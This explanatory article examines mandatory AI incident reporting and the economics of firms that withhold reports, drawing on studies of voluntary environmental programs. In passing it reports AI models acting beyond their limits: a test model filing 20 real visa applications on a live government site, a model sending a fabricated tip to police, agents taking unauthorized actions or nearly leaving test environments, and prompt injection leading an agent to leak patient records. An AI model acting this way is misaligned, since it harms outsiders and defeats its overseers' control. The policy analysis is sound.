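# Mandatory incident reporting for AI developers and the problem of firms that withhold reports

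## What is an AI incident report, and what counts as opting out?

Incident reporting means notifying an outside body, usually a government agency, when a technology has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and employers have worked under some form of it for decades. Governments are now extending it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify these developers by computing power and revenue. The European Union and California have written reporting duties into law, while the US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary guidance.

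Filing an incident report can expose a firm to lawsuits, delay a product and take up weeks of staff time, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Firms with more failures have more to lose by reporting, so where reporting is optional, the public record may be least complete for the firms with the most failures. A legal duty to report looks like the natural remedy. How well it works depends on what firms can still leave out under the law's definitions.

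### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its developer set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Reporting rules use the same terms but draw the line between them in different places.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents by the harm they cause. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call an event an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly injures people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or laws that protect basic rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. An event that causes none of these harms is not an incident, however alarming it is. If it could plausibly have caused them, they call it a hazard,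 a category that includes near misses. The definition of an incident covers deliberate misuse and even harm done before a product exists, as when a developer infringes copyright in training a model.

Other definitions cover both harm and near harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that opened in November 2020, counts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system plays a part, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes both in its working definition, with the caveat that no consensus had emerged by July 2025.

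In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* for firms that train or test agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. ("Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies now use for AI, under an executive order that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator uses to confine the task or keep humans in charge. The definition does not require harm or any effect on outsiders. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but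 carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The agencies also separate control incidents from cyberattacks. A cybersecurity incident, as US law has long defined it, threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, so the system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment causes a control incident but perhaps not a cybersecurity incident. The classification also depends on whether the agent's actions were "uninstructed". If an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

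That autumn, Anthropic disclosed a case that shows how widely the definitions differ. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's live site and submitted that instead. It submitted a total of 20 visa applications in May and August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, which seems right. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard at most, because the harm is hard to identify.

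The table applies both definitions to that case and to some invented ones.

| Event | OECD (Perset and Aranda) | October 2026 guidance (NIST, NSA and CISA) |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent files forms on a live government website and harms nobody | Hazard at most | Control incident |
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to empty a stranger's bank account | Incident | Outside the definition |
| An attacker's hidden commands make an agent leak patients' records | Incident | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident |
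| A diagnostic model misreads a scan and a patient suffers for it | Incident | Outside the definition |
| A safeguard stops an agent that was about to leave its test environment | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Control near-miss |

NIST plans separate guidance on misuse and ordinary malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so the agencies did not overlook them. Still, the same conduct could leave a company with no recorded incidents under one definition and many under the other.

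### The report and its uses

An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. This definition closely follows Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an industry body of frontier developers. The Forum contrasts reporting with information sharing, which happens continuously and in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. Reports go one way, from firm to authority, after the event and within a set time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that, across sectors, businesses are usually required to report, while users and the public may do so voluntarily.

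*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 candidate criteria for the contents of a report to 29, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include the date, the severity and type of harm, and the system involved. Even plain fields leave room for interpretation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the example of an incident's "end date", which could be the day the firm fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

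People want these reports mainly to warn others, learn what caused incidents and hold firms to account, though they have other uses, such as pricing insurance. A late or missing report harms each of these purposes differently.

One purpose of an incident report is to warn the people affected. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. Nobody at the company noticed for 72 days, according to a security executive's TechRadar article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The police did not learn that the tip came from a machine until early October.

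The same executive describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet, although the models on them had been told they were in an offline simulation. Any developer that hires outside evaluators could make this mistake. Because Anthropic disclosed the cause, other developers can check for it instead of discovering it through their own failures.

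Officials can hold someone accountable for an incident only if they know whom to question. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. If it had not, the State Department would probably have had 20 unfinished forms and not known whom to ask about them.

These aims are in tension. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A more informative report may therefore expose the firm to greater legal risk.

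### Voluntary schemes and universal participation rules

A firm may join, leave or ignore a voluntary reporting scheme without breaking the law. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. The October 2026 guidance is also voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the guidance asks developers to meet any legal duties they have and then share further information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA.

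In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. They opened with a laboratory that finds a dangerous new capability in its model and must choose whether to tell the public, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. They hoped that confidentiality and the goodwill of regulators would persuade firms to report. Under any voluntary scheme, however, a firm can still lawfully choose the quiet patch.

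A universal participation rule takes that choice away by making reporting a duty of every firm in a defined group, usually as a condition of being allowed to operate. The rule is universal only within that group, so much of the industry's activity can fall outside it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires reports of serious incidents only for systems it classes as high-risk and for general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk, and that for those models it binds the providers but not the companies that deploy them.

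### Five ways of opting out

Opting out, in the broad sense needed here, is any way of not reporting, whatever the motive. A firm can do it in five ways:

- *Not joining.* A company declines to sign the information-sharing agreement that its competitors have signed.
- *Staying below a threshold.* A developer trains its next model with slightly less computing power than the amount at which the legal duty begins.
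- *Classing the event as not reportable.* An agent leaves its test environment after reading a stranger's web page, and the company files the episode under prompt injection without checking whether the page contained any commands.
- *Not looking.* A company keeps no record of what its agents do on the network and never learns that one of them broke into a supplier's server.
- *Withholding a report that is due.* Managers recognize a reportable incident and let the deadline pass.

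A duty to report stops the firms it covers from opting out by not joining a reporting scheme. By itself, it doesn't stop them from avoiding reports through thresholds, classification, poor monitoring or disobedience, and only evidence can show how far firms do this. Withholding a required report is the only one of these that is always a clear breach. A small developer may fall below a threshold because it is small, and a company may classify an event as minor because it was.

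Classification leaves the most room for honest disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that not every anomaly or near miss should trigger a formal report. It says voluntary channels suit early-warning signals better, and that very broad mandatory triggers could discourage firms from sharing those signals at all. This is reasonable, since an agency that receives every false alarm may miss a real incident. But the Forum's members are the firms that would have to report, and they would also be the first to decide whether an event qualifies. NIST, the NSA and CISA likewise ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list incident severity scores among areas for future work.

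Poor monitoring is hard to judge from outside. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional network, device and identity monitoring may miss unauthorized actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A firm can therefore miss an incident without being careless, but it can also miss one because it chose not to buy the tools that would detect it, and its records would look the same in both cases.

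### Adverse selection and underreporting

Economists use the term adverse selection when people choose whether to join a group and those who know the worst about themselves end up over- or under-represented in it. In the textbook case, people who know they are ill are more eager to buy insurance, so the insurer's customers are sicker than the population. In incident reporting, by contrast, the firms with the most to report stay out, so the record covers only the other firms.

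Underreporting is the gap between the incidents at firms in the pool that met a reporting rule's criteria and those the firms reported. It differs from adverse selection, which concerns which firms are in the pool.

Suppose four developers have 2, 2, 2 and 14 incidents in a year. Under a voluntary scheme, the firm with 14 stays out and the others report everything. No participating firm underreports, but the record contains only 6 of the 20 incidents and suggests an average of 2 per firm, when the true average is 5. If reporting becomes compulsory, all four firms take part, which removes this kind of adverse selection. But if the worst firm reports 2 incidents and withholds 12, the record contains 8 of the 20 incidents and all four firms look equally safe. The regulator is hardly better off than before, and may be worse off, because the record now includes a falsely low count for the worst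 firm.

If every firm had withheld half of its incidents, the record would have shown 1, 1, 1 and 7. It would still have been badly incomplete, but readers could have seen which firm had the most incidents. So whether the firms with the most incidents also withhold the largest share of them matters as much as the overall rate of withholding.

It is easy to list the firms that have not joined a scheme, but measuring underreporting requires a count of incidents from another source, and for AI such counts are poor. Croxton and colleagues think the existing databases, which rely mainly on the news media, probably hold a small fraction of the total. The security executive in TechRadar writes that four frontier developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions between July and October 2026, and he puts the real number at more than 80 by his own tally. Even if he is right, the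 difference does not strictly measure underreporting, because some of those events may not have fallen under any reporting rule.

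## Why do voluntary schemes miss the firms with the most to report?

Without a reliable count of AI incidents, nobody can check directly whether the developers with the most incidents are the ones that don't report them. The reasons to expect this pattern come from economic theory and from voluntary programs in older industries, where researchers had better data.

### Used cars and incident reports

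*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens to a market when sellers know how good their goods are and buyers do not. Suppose five people want to sell cars worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will offer the average, $6,000. The owners of the two best cars refuse, so the average value of the remaining cars drops to $4,000. Buyers then lower their offer, the owner of the $6,000 car leaves too, and the process continues until only the worst car, the "lemon", remains. Buyers would have paid more for the better cars, but the owners could not prove what the cars were worth.

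Voluntary reporting schemes have the same gap in knowledge as Akerlof's car market, because a developer usually knows more than the public about how many incidents it has had. In Akerlof's market, the owners of bad cars are glad to stay because offering a car for sale reveals nothing about it. A firm that joins a reporting scheme, however, is supposed to reveal its incidents. This does the most damage to the firms with the most incidents, so they stay out.

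### When silence gives a firm away

There is a serious argument that firms cannot hide this way for long. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) consider sellers who can prove their claims, as a company can with an audited statement. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is bad for his product, so sellers of good products have every reason to disclose what they know.

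Suppose five firms had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 incidents last year. Each firm can prove its number at no cost and wants to look as safe as possible. The public assumes that each silent firm had the average number of incidents among silent firms. At the start every firm is silent, so the public assumes 4 incidents each. The firms with 0 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish, which raises the average for the rest.

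| Firms still silent (by number of incidents) | What the public assumes about each | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | The firms with 0 and 2 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 6 | The firm with 4 |
| 6, 8 | 7 | The firm with 6 |
| 8 | 8 | Nobody |

Economists call it unraveling when each firm with a better record than its silent competitors publishes that record, until only the worst firm stays silent and the public can work out its record anyway. If this worked for AI developers, governments would hardly need to compel anyone to report.

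### Why firms can stay silent anyway

Unraveling depends on conditions that incident reporting rarely meets. One is that a firm can prove its record is complete. A developer can easily prove that an incident happened, but proving that no others did is much harder. Unless somebody checks, a firm with 8 incidents can publish 2 of them and appear to be one of the safer firms.

The public must also know that the firm has something to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can protect a firm when outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product, and the test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but says nothing about a bad one, so when the seller is silent, buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

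Voluntary reporting can miss the firms with the most incidents when some firms don't keep records. Suppose there are ten firms, two each with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 incidents, and only one firm in each pair keeps records. The five firms without records have nothing to publish, while the record-keeping firms with 0, 2 and 4 incidents publish. The seven silent firms average about 4.9 incidents, so the record-keeping firms with 6 and 8 look better if they stay silent. Outsiders can't tell them apart from the five firms that don't know their own numbers.

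AI developers fit this description well. Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that ordinary monitoring may miss what agents do. A developer that has announced nothing may therefore have found nothing. Readers may also be less suspicious than the model assumes. Anyone who counts the entries in an incident database treats a silent firm as having had no incidents, rather than an average number.

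Unraveling can also stop when publishing itself hurts a firm, as another accounting scholar, Robert Verrecchia, showed in 1983. Suppose publishing any number hurts each of the five firms in the earlier example as much as 1.5 extra incidents would. The firms with 0, 2 and 4 incidents still publish. The firm with 6 stays silent because publishing would leave it as badly off as if it had 7.5, while silence makes it look like a firm with 7. The public can infer that the two silent firms average 7 incidents, but not which of them has more.

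With incidents, a firm's expected loss from reporting also tends to rise with the number of reports, because each one takes staff time and may bring its own lawsuit. Suppose a voluntary scheme gives every member a benefit worth 5, such as technical help and a regulator's goodwill, and a firm expects to lose 1 for each incident it reports.

| Incidents | Benefit of joining | Cost of reporting | Net gain | Joins? |
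|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | −1 | No |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | −3 | No |

The scheme's members average 2 incidents each, while all five firms average 4. The record contains 6 of the 20 incidents, all of them genuine. In general, a firm joins if it has fewer incidents than the benefit divided by the cost per report. To attract the firm with the most incidents here, the scheme would need to offer a benefit above 8 or bring the cost per report below 0.625.

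A firm's absence is weak evidence of a bad record. Someone who knew the benefit and the cost could infer that the two absent firms had at least 5 incidents each, but outsiders know neither figure, and both vary between firms. A firm may stay out because its lawyers are cautious or because it is too small to spare the staff.

The example also assumes that members report every incident. If nobody checks, the firm with 8 incidents can join, report none of them and still get the full benefit of 5.

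### What happened in voluntary programs

Something like this happened in WasteWise, a voluntary program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up in 1994 to reduce waste. Members chose their own goals and were supposed to report their results every year. In return they got free technical advice and public recognition, and they could advertise their membership whether or not they reported. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) found that only about 150 members, roughly a fifth, reported their results in 1999. At the time of the study, the EPA had not dropped any member for not reporting.

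The low figure does not prove that members that didn't report had bad results. Reporting takes work, and an organization that joined because it was free may not have bothered. Delmas and Keller also expected organizations to withhold bad results that could damage their reputations, so they predicted that those with more experience of cutting waste would report more often. Members that didn't report to the EPA were also less likely to answer Delmas and Keller's survey. The survey went to all 947 members and received 106 replies. Members that reported to the EPA sent 64 of those replies, or 60 percent, but made up only about a fifth of the program.

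A better test needs a measure of each firm's performance that does not depend on its willingness to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used such a measure for the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the decade before the launch, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another. This is another obstacle to unraveling, because a safe firm gains little by publishing its record if the public blames the whole industry.

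Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how individual members were doing. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

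King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took emissions from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry that year.

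Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. The correlation between membership and a firm's relative emissions was weak (about 0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the pattern held after King and Lenox controlled for a firm's size, its public profile and how much it specialized in chemicals.

The worst firms stay out in the five-firm example, but heavy polluters had little to lose by joining Responsible Care because, as in Akerlof's car market, taking part revealed almost nothing about them. Membership also gave them some protection, since after an accident they could argue that they had followed the industry's accepted practice. A voluntary scheme can therefore attract the worst firms if it doesn't make them show their records.

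Membership did not seem to make firms cleaner either. In the simpler comparison, members improved their emissions relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warn against claiming that the program did harm and say only that they found no sign of a benefit. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

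King and Lenox could find out which firms joined this voluntary program only because federal law already required plants to report their emissions to the Toxic Release Inventory. They note that the same study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent inventory to check voluntary reports against.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in Lenox (2003), *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, the more polluting firms tended to join at least one program, while the cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox infers that the threat of expulsion discourages poor performers from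 joining.

That explanation is plausible, but four programs are too few to establish it, and Lenox presents it as speculation. Clean firms may also join to impress customers. Nash reports that the textile industry's trade association made its environmental code optional, and about a third of members adopted it. Those members tended to supply clothing companies such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct.

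The finding about expulsion is less encouraging for incident reporting than for programs that award a badge for clean production. Those programs do better if dirty firms stay away, but a reporting scheme loses the incident reports of any firm that leaves. Something similar may have happened in Responsible Care after 1996. The association's board gave a committee the names of lagging firms, board members and staff urged those firms to do more, and some reportedly resigned.

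Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in all voluntary programs between attracting members and upholding standards. In a reporting scheme, strict rules may drive out the firms with the most incidents, and lax ones let them join and report nothing. The chemical industry eventually tightened its program. Responding to critics in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. These changes may well have improved members' conduct, but a trade association cannot impose its rules on a company that leaves.

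### The penalty on firms that look hardest

King and Lenox cautioned that members of Responsible Care may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully or more accurately, a problem that matters even more for incidents. They tried to limit it by using only chemicals that had been on the register throughout, but they could not rule it out.

Incident counts are probably more vulnerable to this than emissions. A plant's managers know which chemicals they buy and can estimate how much escapes. A developer may learn that an agent broke its rules only if somebody searches the logs. The number of incidents that a firm reports depends on how many it had, what share of them it found and what share of those it disclosed. Two firms that disclose everything they find can still produce misleading figures:

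| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share the firm finds | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents reported | 9 | 4 |

Firm B had twice as many incidents as Firm A but appears more than twice as safe, even though neither firm lied or withheld a report. Dividing the counts by hours of use would correct for the firms' size, but not for how hard each firm looked for incidents.

If customers, journalists and regulators compare raw counts, a firm that improves its monitoring makes itself look worse. In the scheme where joining is worth 5, a firm that finds only 4 of its 8 incidents gains 1 by taking part. If it buys better tools and finds all 8, taking part would leave it 3 worse off. It can leave the scheme, withhold some reports, or decide not to buy the tools. The first two keep known incidents out of the record, and the third leaves the other 4 undiscovered. So a voluntary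 record may be missing some of the most careful firms as well as the most dangerous ones.

Lenox describes another way that openness can hurt a firm. Outsiders often know too little to judge individual firms, and activists may target a company that publishes information because it gives them something to examine. Activists can only criticize failures they know about, so this is not necessarily unfair. But a manager who sees a competitor targeted for publishing has a reason to publish less.

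To correct for differences in how hard firms look, an auditor could plant test incidents in each firm's systems and see how many its staff catch. If Firm A caught 18 out of 20, its 9 reports would suggest about 10 real incidents. If Firm B caught 4 out of 20, its 4 reports would suggest about 20, so Firm B would correctly rank as having more incidents. The estimate would be rough, because planted incidents may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, and firms would have to give the auditor access to their systems. Without such an estimate, a ranking of frontier developers by the incidents they disclosed in 2026 could reflect how thoroughly they searched rather than how many incidents they had.

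## What changes when reporting becomes compulsory?

When every firm must take part, the regulator has a list of those that owe it reports and can ask why a firm has filed nothing. But managers still decide what to file, so a firm with many incidents can choose to report only a few of them. Whether it reports them all depends a good deal on how much it would lose by reporting them and how much by withholding them.

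### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Consider a firm that has had an incident, has a legal duty to report it, and cares only about money. If it files the report, it expects to lose an amount R through lawsuits, delay, damage to its reputation and staff time. If it withholds the report, the incident may come to light anyway, with probability p, and the firm then loses an amount S, the sanction. On average, withholding costs p × S. The firm therefore reports only when

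R < p × S

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a firm $5 million, the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a withheld report, and the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's law on frontier developers. Withholding would then cost the firm $200,000 on average, which is $4.8 million less than reporting. Better detection would not make reporting the cheaper choice, because withholding would cost only $1 million even if the regulator were certain to find out.

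| Sanction (S) | Detection probability (p) | Average cost of withholding | Cost of reporting (R) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2 | $0.2 million | $5 million | Withhold |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million | $5 million | Withhold |
| $10 million | 0.2 | $2 million | $5 million | Withhold |
| $25 million | 0.2 | $5 million | $5 million | Neither |
| $30 million | 0.2 | $6 million | $5 million | Report |

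To deter withholding, the sanction must exceed the cost of reporting divided by the probability that inspectors catch a withheld incident. If they catch one in five, the sanction must be more than five times the cost of reporting, which here means more than $25 million.

With the $1 million cap, the firm reports only incidents that cost it less than $200,000 to report. These are likely to be minor, because a serious incident brings more lawsuits and worse publicity. A duty with a low cap could therefore fill the record with minor incidents and leave out the serious ones.

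Environmental law provides some evidence of this pattern. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined an EPA policy that lowers fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they discover themselves. The disclosed violations were typically minor compared with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Part of the gap may arise because inspectors look for serious violations. Disclosure was also optional, so the study does not test the effect of a legal duty to report.

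Serious incidents are sometimes harder to hide. If an AI system injures people, the victims or journalists may find out, so the probability of discovery is high. But if an agent gets around its restrictions on a company's own servers and harms nobody, that probability may be close to zero, however worrying the event.

### What the models of self-reporting add

Economists worked out this logic in the early 1990s. Arun Malik's 1993 article dealt with pollution that is partly random, so a firm may have to report a bad result it did not choose. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, covered law enforcement in general, from toxic spills to road accidents. According to *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement*, both articles conclude that self-reporting saves a regulator money by letting it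 focus its monitoring on fewer firms.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the government sets a lower penalty for people who report what they did than for people inspectors catch. Hit-and-run laws work roughly like this, since a driver who causes an accident and fails to report it commits a separate crime. A person reports if the lower penalty is no more than p times the higher one. This is the same condition as before, except that the government chooses R.

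The best scheme sets the penalty for firms that report an incident equal to the penalty for firms that get caught, multiplied by the probability of inspection. Suppose 40 of 100 firms have had a reportable incident and the regulator inspects one firm in five. Without self-reporting, it makes 20 inspections. If firms that report pay a fifth of what firms that get caught pay, all 40 report, and the regulator inspects only a fifth of the other 60, or 12 firms. A firm that has an incident expects to pay the same as before, so it has just as much reason to prevent one.

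Kaplow and Shavell find that when harms vary in size, inspectors should look most often at those who report nothing. People who admit to the worst acts need no inspection, because they have already paid the highest penalty. A regulator that instead sent its inspectors to those who report would add to the burden of reporting.

An AI regulator could not copy this scheme unchanged, because it controls only part of R. It can reduce the fine for a developer that comes forward, but the developer may still lose customers and face lawsuits. To change the developer's choice, the regulator has to raise p or S, or offer a safe harbor that limits those losses.

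Kaplow and Shavell also suggest reasons why many people fail to report. The reduction in penalty may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty, or they may not know that they have broken a rule. Some also know from their circumstances that nobody is likely to find out. The last reason matters a great deal for AI, because a developer can often tell which incidents left traces outside the company.

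Suppose reporting an incident costs a firm $5 million (R) and being caught withholding one costs it $30 million (S). If every incident had a 0.2 probability of detection, withholding would have an expected cost of $6 million, so the firm would report them all. But if half of its incidents left traces and had a probability of 0.35, while the other half had a probability of 0.05, the average would still be 0.2, but the expected cost of withholding would be $10.5 million for the first group and $1.5 million for the second. The firm would report the incidents that outsiders were more likely to discover and hide the rest.

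Poor inspections have a similar effect. If a regulator inspects one firm in five and its inspectors miss half of the incidents, a firm that withholds a report has a 10% chance of being caught rather than 20%. The sanction would then have to exceed $50 million to deter withholding.

### Losses beyond the fine

A firm caught hiding an incident usually loses more than the fine, because the lawsuits and bad publicity it hoped to avoid may follow anyway. In the first example, getting caught would then cost the firm $5 million in such losses plus the $1 million fine. If the probability of detection, p, were 0.2, withholding would still cost only $1.2 million on average, so the firm would stay silent. But it would now report if p rose above about 0.83. If juries and customers also punished the cover-up, and the losses other than the fine doubled to $10 million, it would report at any p above about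 0.45. The firm would stay silent despite certain detection only if it stood to lose nothing but the fine.

Losing permission to operate could matter more than any of this. Suppose a regulator that discovers a cover-up suspends the firm in one case out of four, and a suspension costs the firm $120 million. With p at 0.2, this threat adds 0.2 × 0.25 × $120 million, or $6 million, to the average cost of withholding, which is enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. But the threat works only if managers believe it, and they know that a regulator may hesitate to suspend a firm whose models hospitals and banks rely on.

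Firms also employ people who want to obey the law or think that hiding an incident is wrong. An engineer who disagrees with management may go to the regulator. This possibility raises p, and managers who fear it may decide to report.

Firms do not always act as the expected penalties would predict. In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) explain, without relying on conscience, why a surprisingly large share of firms obey pollution limits even though expected penalties are low. They find that when firms must report their own emissions, lower fines for exceeding the limit can increase compliance. This fits the reporting condition, since a firm that admits a violation also exposes itself to the fine for it. The condition is therefore better at identifying which firms are under pressure to stay silent than at predicting what each of them will do.

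### A reason not to look

If the law punishes firms for hiding known incidents but not for failing to find them, a heavier sanction can discourage firms from looking. With a sanction of $30 million in the first example, a firm that finds an incident will report it, which costs $5 million. A firm that never finds the incident avoids both that cost and the risk of the sanction.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes this problem for firms that can pay to test their products. Suppose half of all products are dangerous. A firm earns $25 million if customers know its product is safe, $1 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they know nobody has tested it.

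Suppose disclosure is compulsory and a firm that tests its product is equally likely to earn $25 million or $1 million. That is $13 million on average, compared with $9 million if it doesn't test, so the firm will pay up to $4 million for a test. If disclosure is voluntary, firms with bad results can stay silent, and customers can't tell them from firms that never tested. Customers therefore become warier of every silent firm, which earns, say, $5 million. A firm that tests now earns either $25 million or $5 million. That average of $15 million is $10 million more than it would earn without testing, so it will pay up to $10 million for a test. If the test costs $7 million, firms will run it only when disclosure is voluntary.

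Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. When disclosure is compulsory, customers learn more of what firms know, but firms know less because they run fewer tests. The advantage of voluntary disclosure in their model is that some of the extra tests show that products are safe, and firms announce those results. Incident reports contain bad news, so the extra tests would add little to an incident record.

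The incentive not to look is probably also weaker for AI developers than in the model, where firms can't use what they learn to make their products safer. A developer that finds out why an agent broke its rules can fix the problem before it causes a more expensive incident.

The two rules have the same effect in the model if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because customers then no longer care about the risk. Full compensation is hard to achieve for AI incidents that have no obvious victim or whose harm nobody can measure. Compulsory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could control how hard firms look for risks, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US rules that require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. A rule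 on monitoring AI agents would have similar gaps, because regulators would have to decide in advance which kinds of behavior developers should look for.

### Too many reports

Heavy penalties can also bring in too many reports. Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that excessive fines make banks report so much that the reports lose their value. The government fines a bank for missing a transaction that later proves to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one, so banks report whenever they are in doubt.

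Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to file and the fine for a missed transaction is $100,000. The bank then reports any transaction with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a fine. If the fine rises to $1 million, that threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. If the bank reports every transaction, investigators learn no more than if it had reported none. Takáts argues that some fine is still needed, because without one banks would have no reason to monitor transactions.

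In a 2006 working paper that preceded the article, Takáts tested the theory against American figures. Fines for failing to report, imposed by the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". These trends fit the theory, but they may have other causes, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

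Evidence from Europe is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the authorities followed up with some action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. The increase included both high-quality and low-quality reports. In the Netherlands, the number of reports fell and their quality improved, according to *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009), which credits Dutch legal institutions and culture. Neither study shows what very large fines would do, but together they suggest that a regulator can enforce a reporting duty without being overwhelmed by useless reports.

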